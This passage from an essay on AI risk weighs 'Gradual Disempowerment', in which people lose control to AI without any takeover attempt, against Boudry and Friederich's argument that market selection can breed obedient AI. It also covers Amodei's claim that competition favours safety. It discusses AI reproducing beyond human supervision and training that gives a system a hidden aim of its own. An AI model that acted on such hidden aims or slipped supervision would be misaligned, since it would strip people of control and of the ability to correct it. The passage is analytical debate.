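In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and organisations that keep people in charge are at a disadvantage. People would still have votes and shares, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would protect them once institutions no longer needed their cooperation.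 An AI adviser with no aims of its own could contribute to this if officials approved whatever it recommended.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks by comparing AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select for docility. They argue that a competitive market doesn't have to produce selfish machines if customers want obedient ones. They agree that AI could become very dangerous if it started to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

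Amodei also thinks competition can favour safety. When a responsible practice draws new recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this claim, which is about competition for staff and doesn't show that customers would pay more for caution.

Boudry and Friederich's reply is convincing about selfishness, since few customers would knowingly buy a system that worked against them. It is much less convincing about agency, because many customers want systems that act for them, as the bookshop's owner did. Customers, like breeders, also have to recognise the trait they are selecting for. They can easily tell whether a system places orders by itself, but not whether training has given it an aim of its own.
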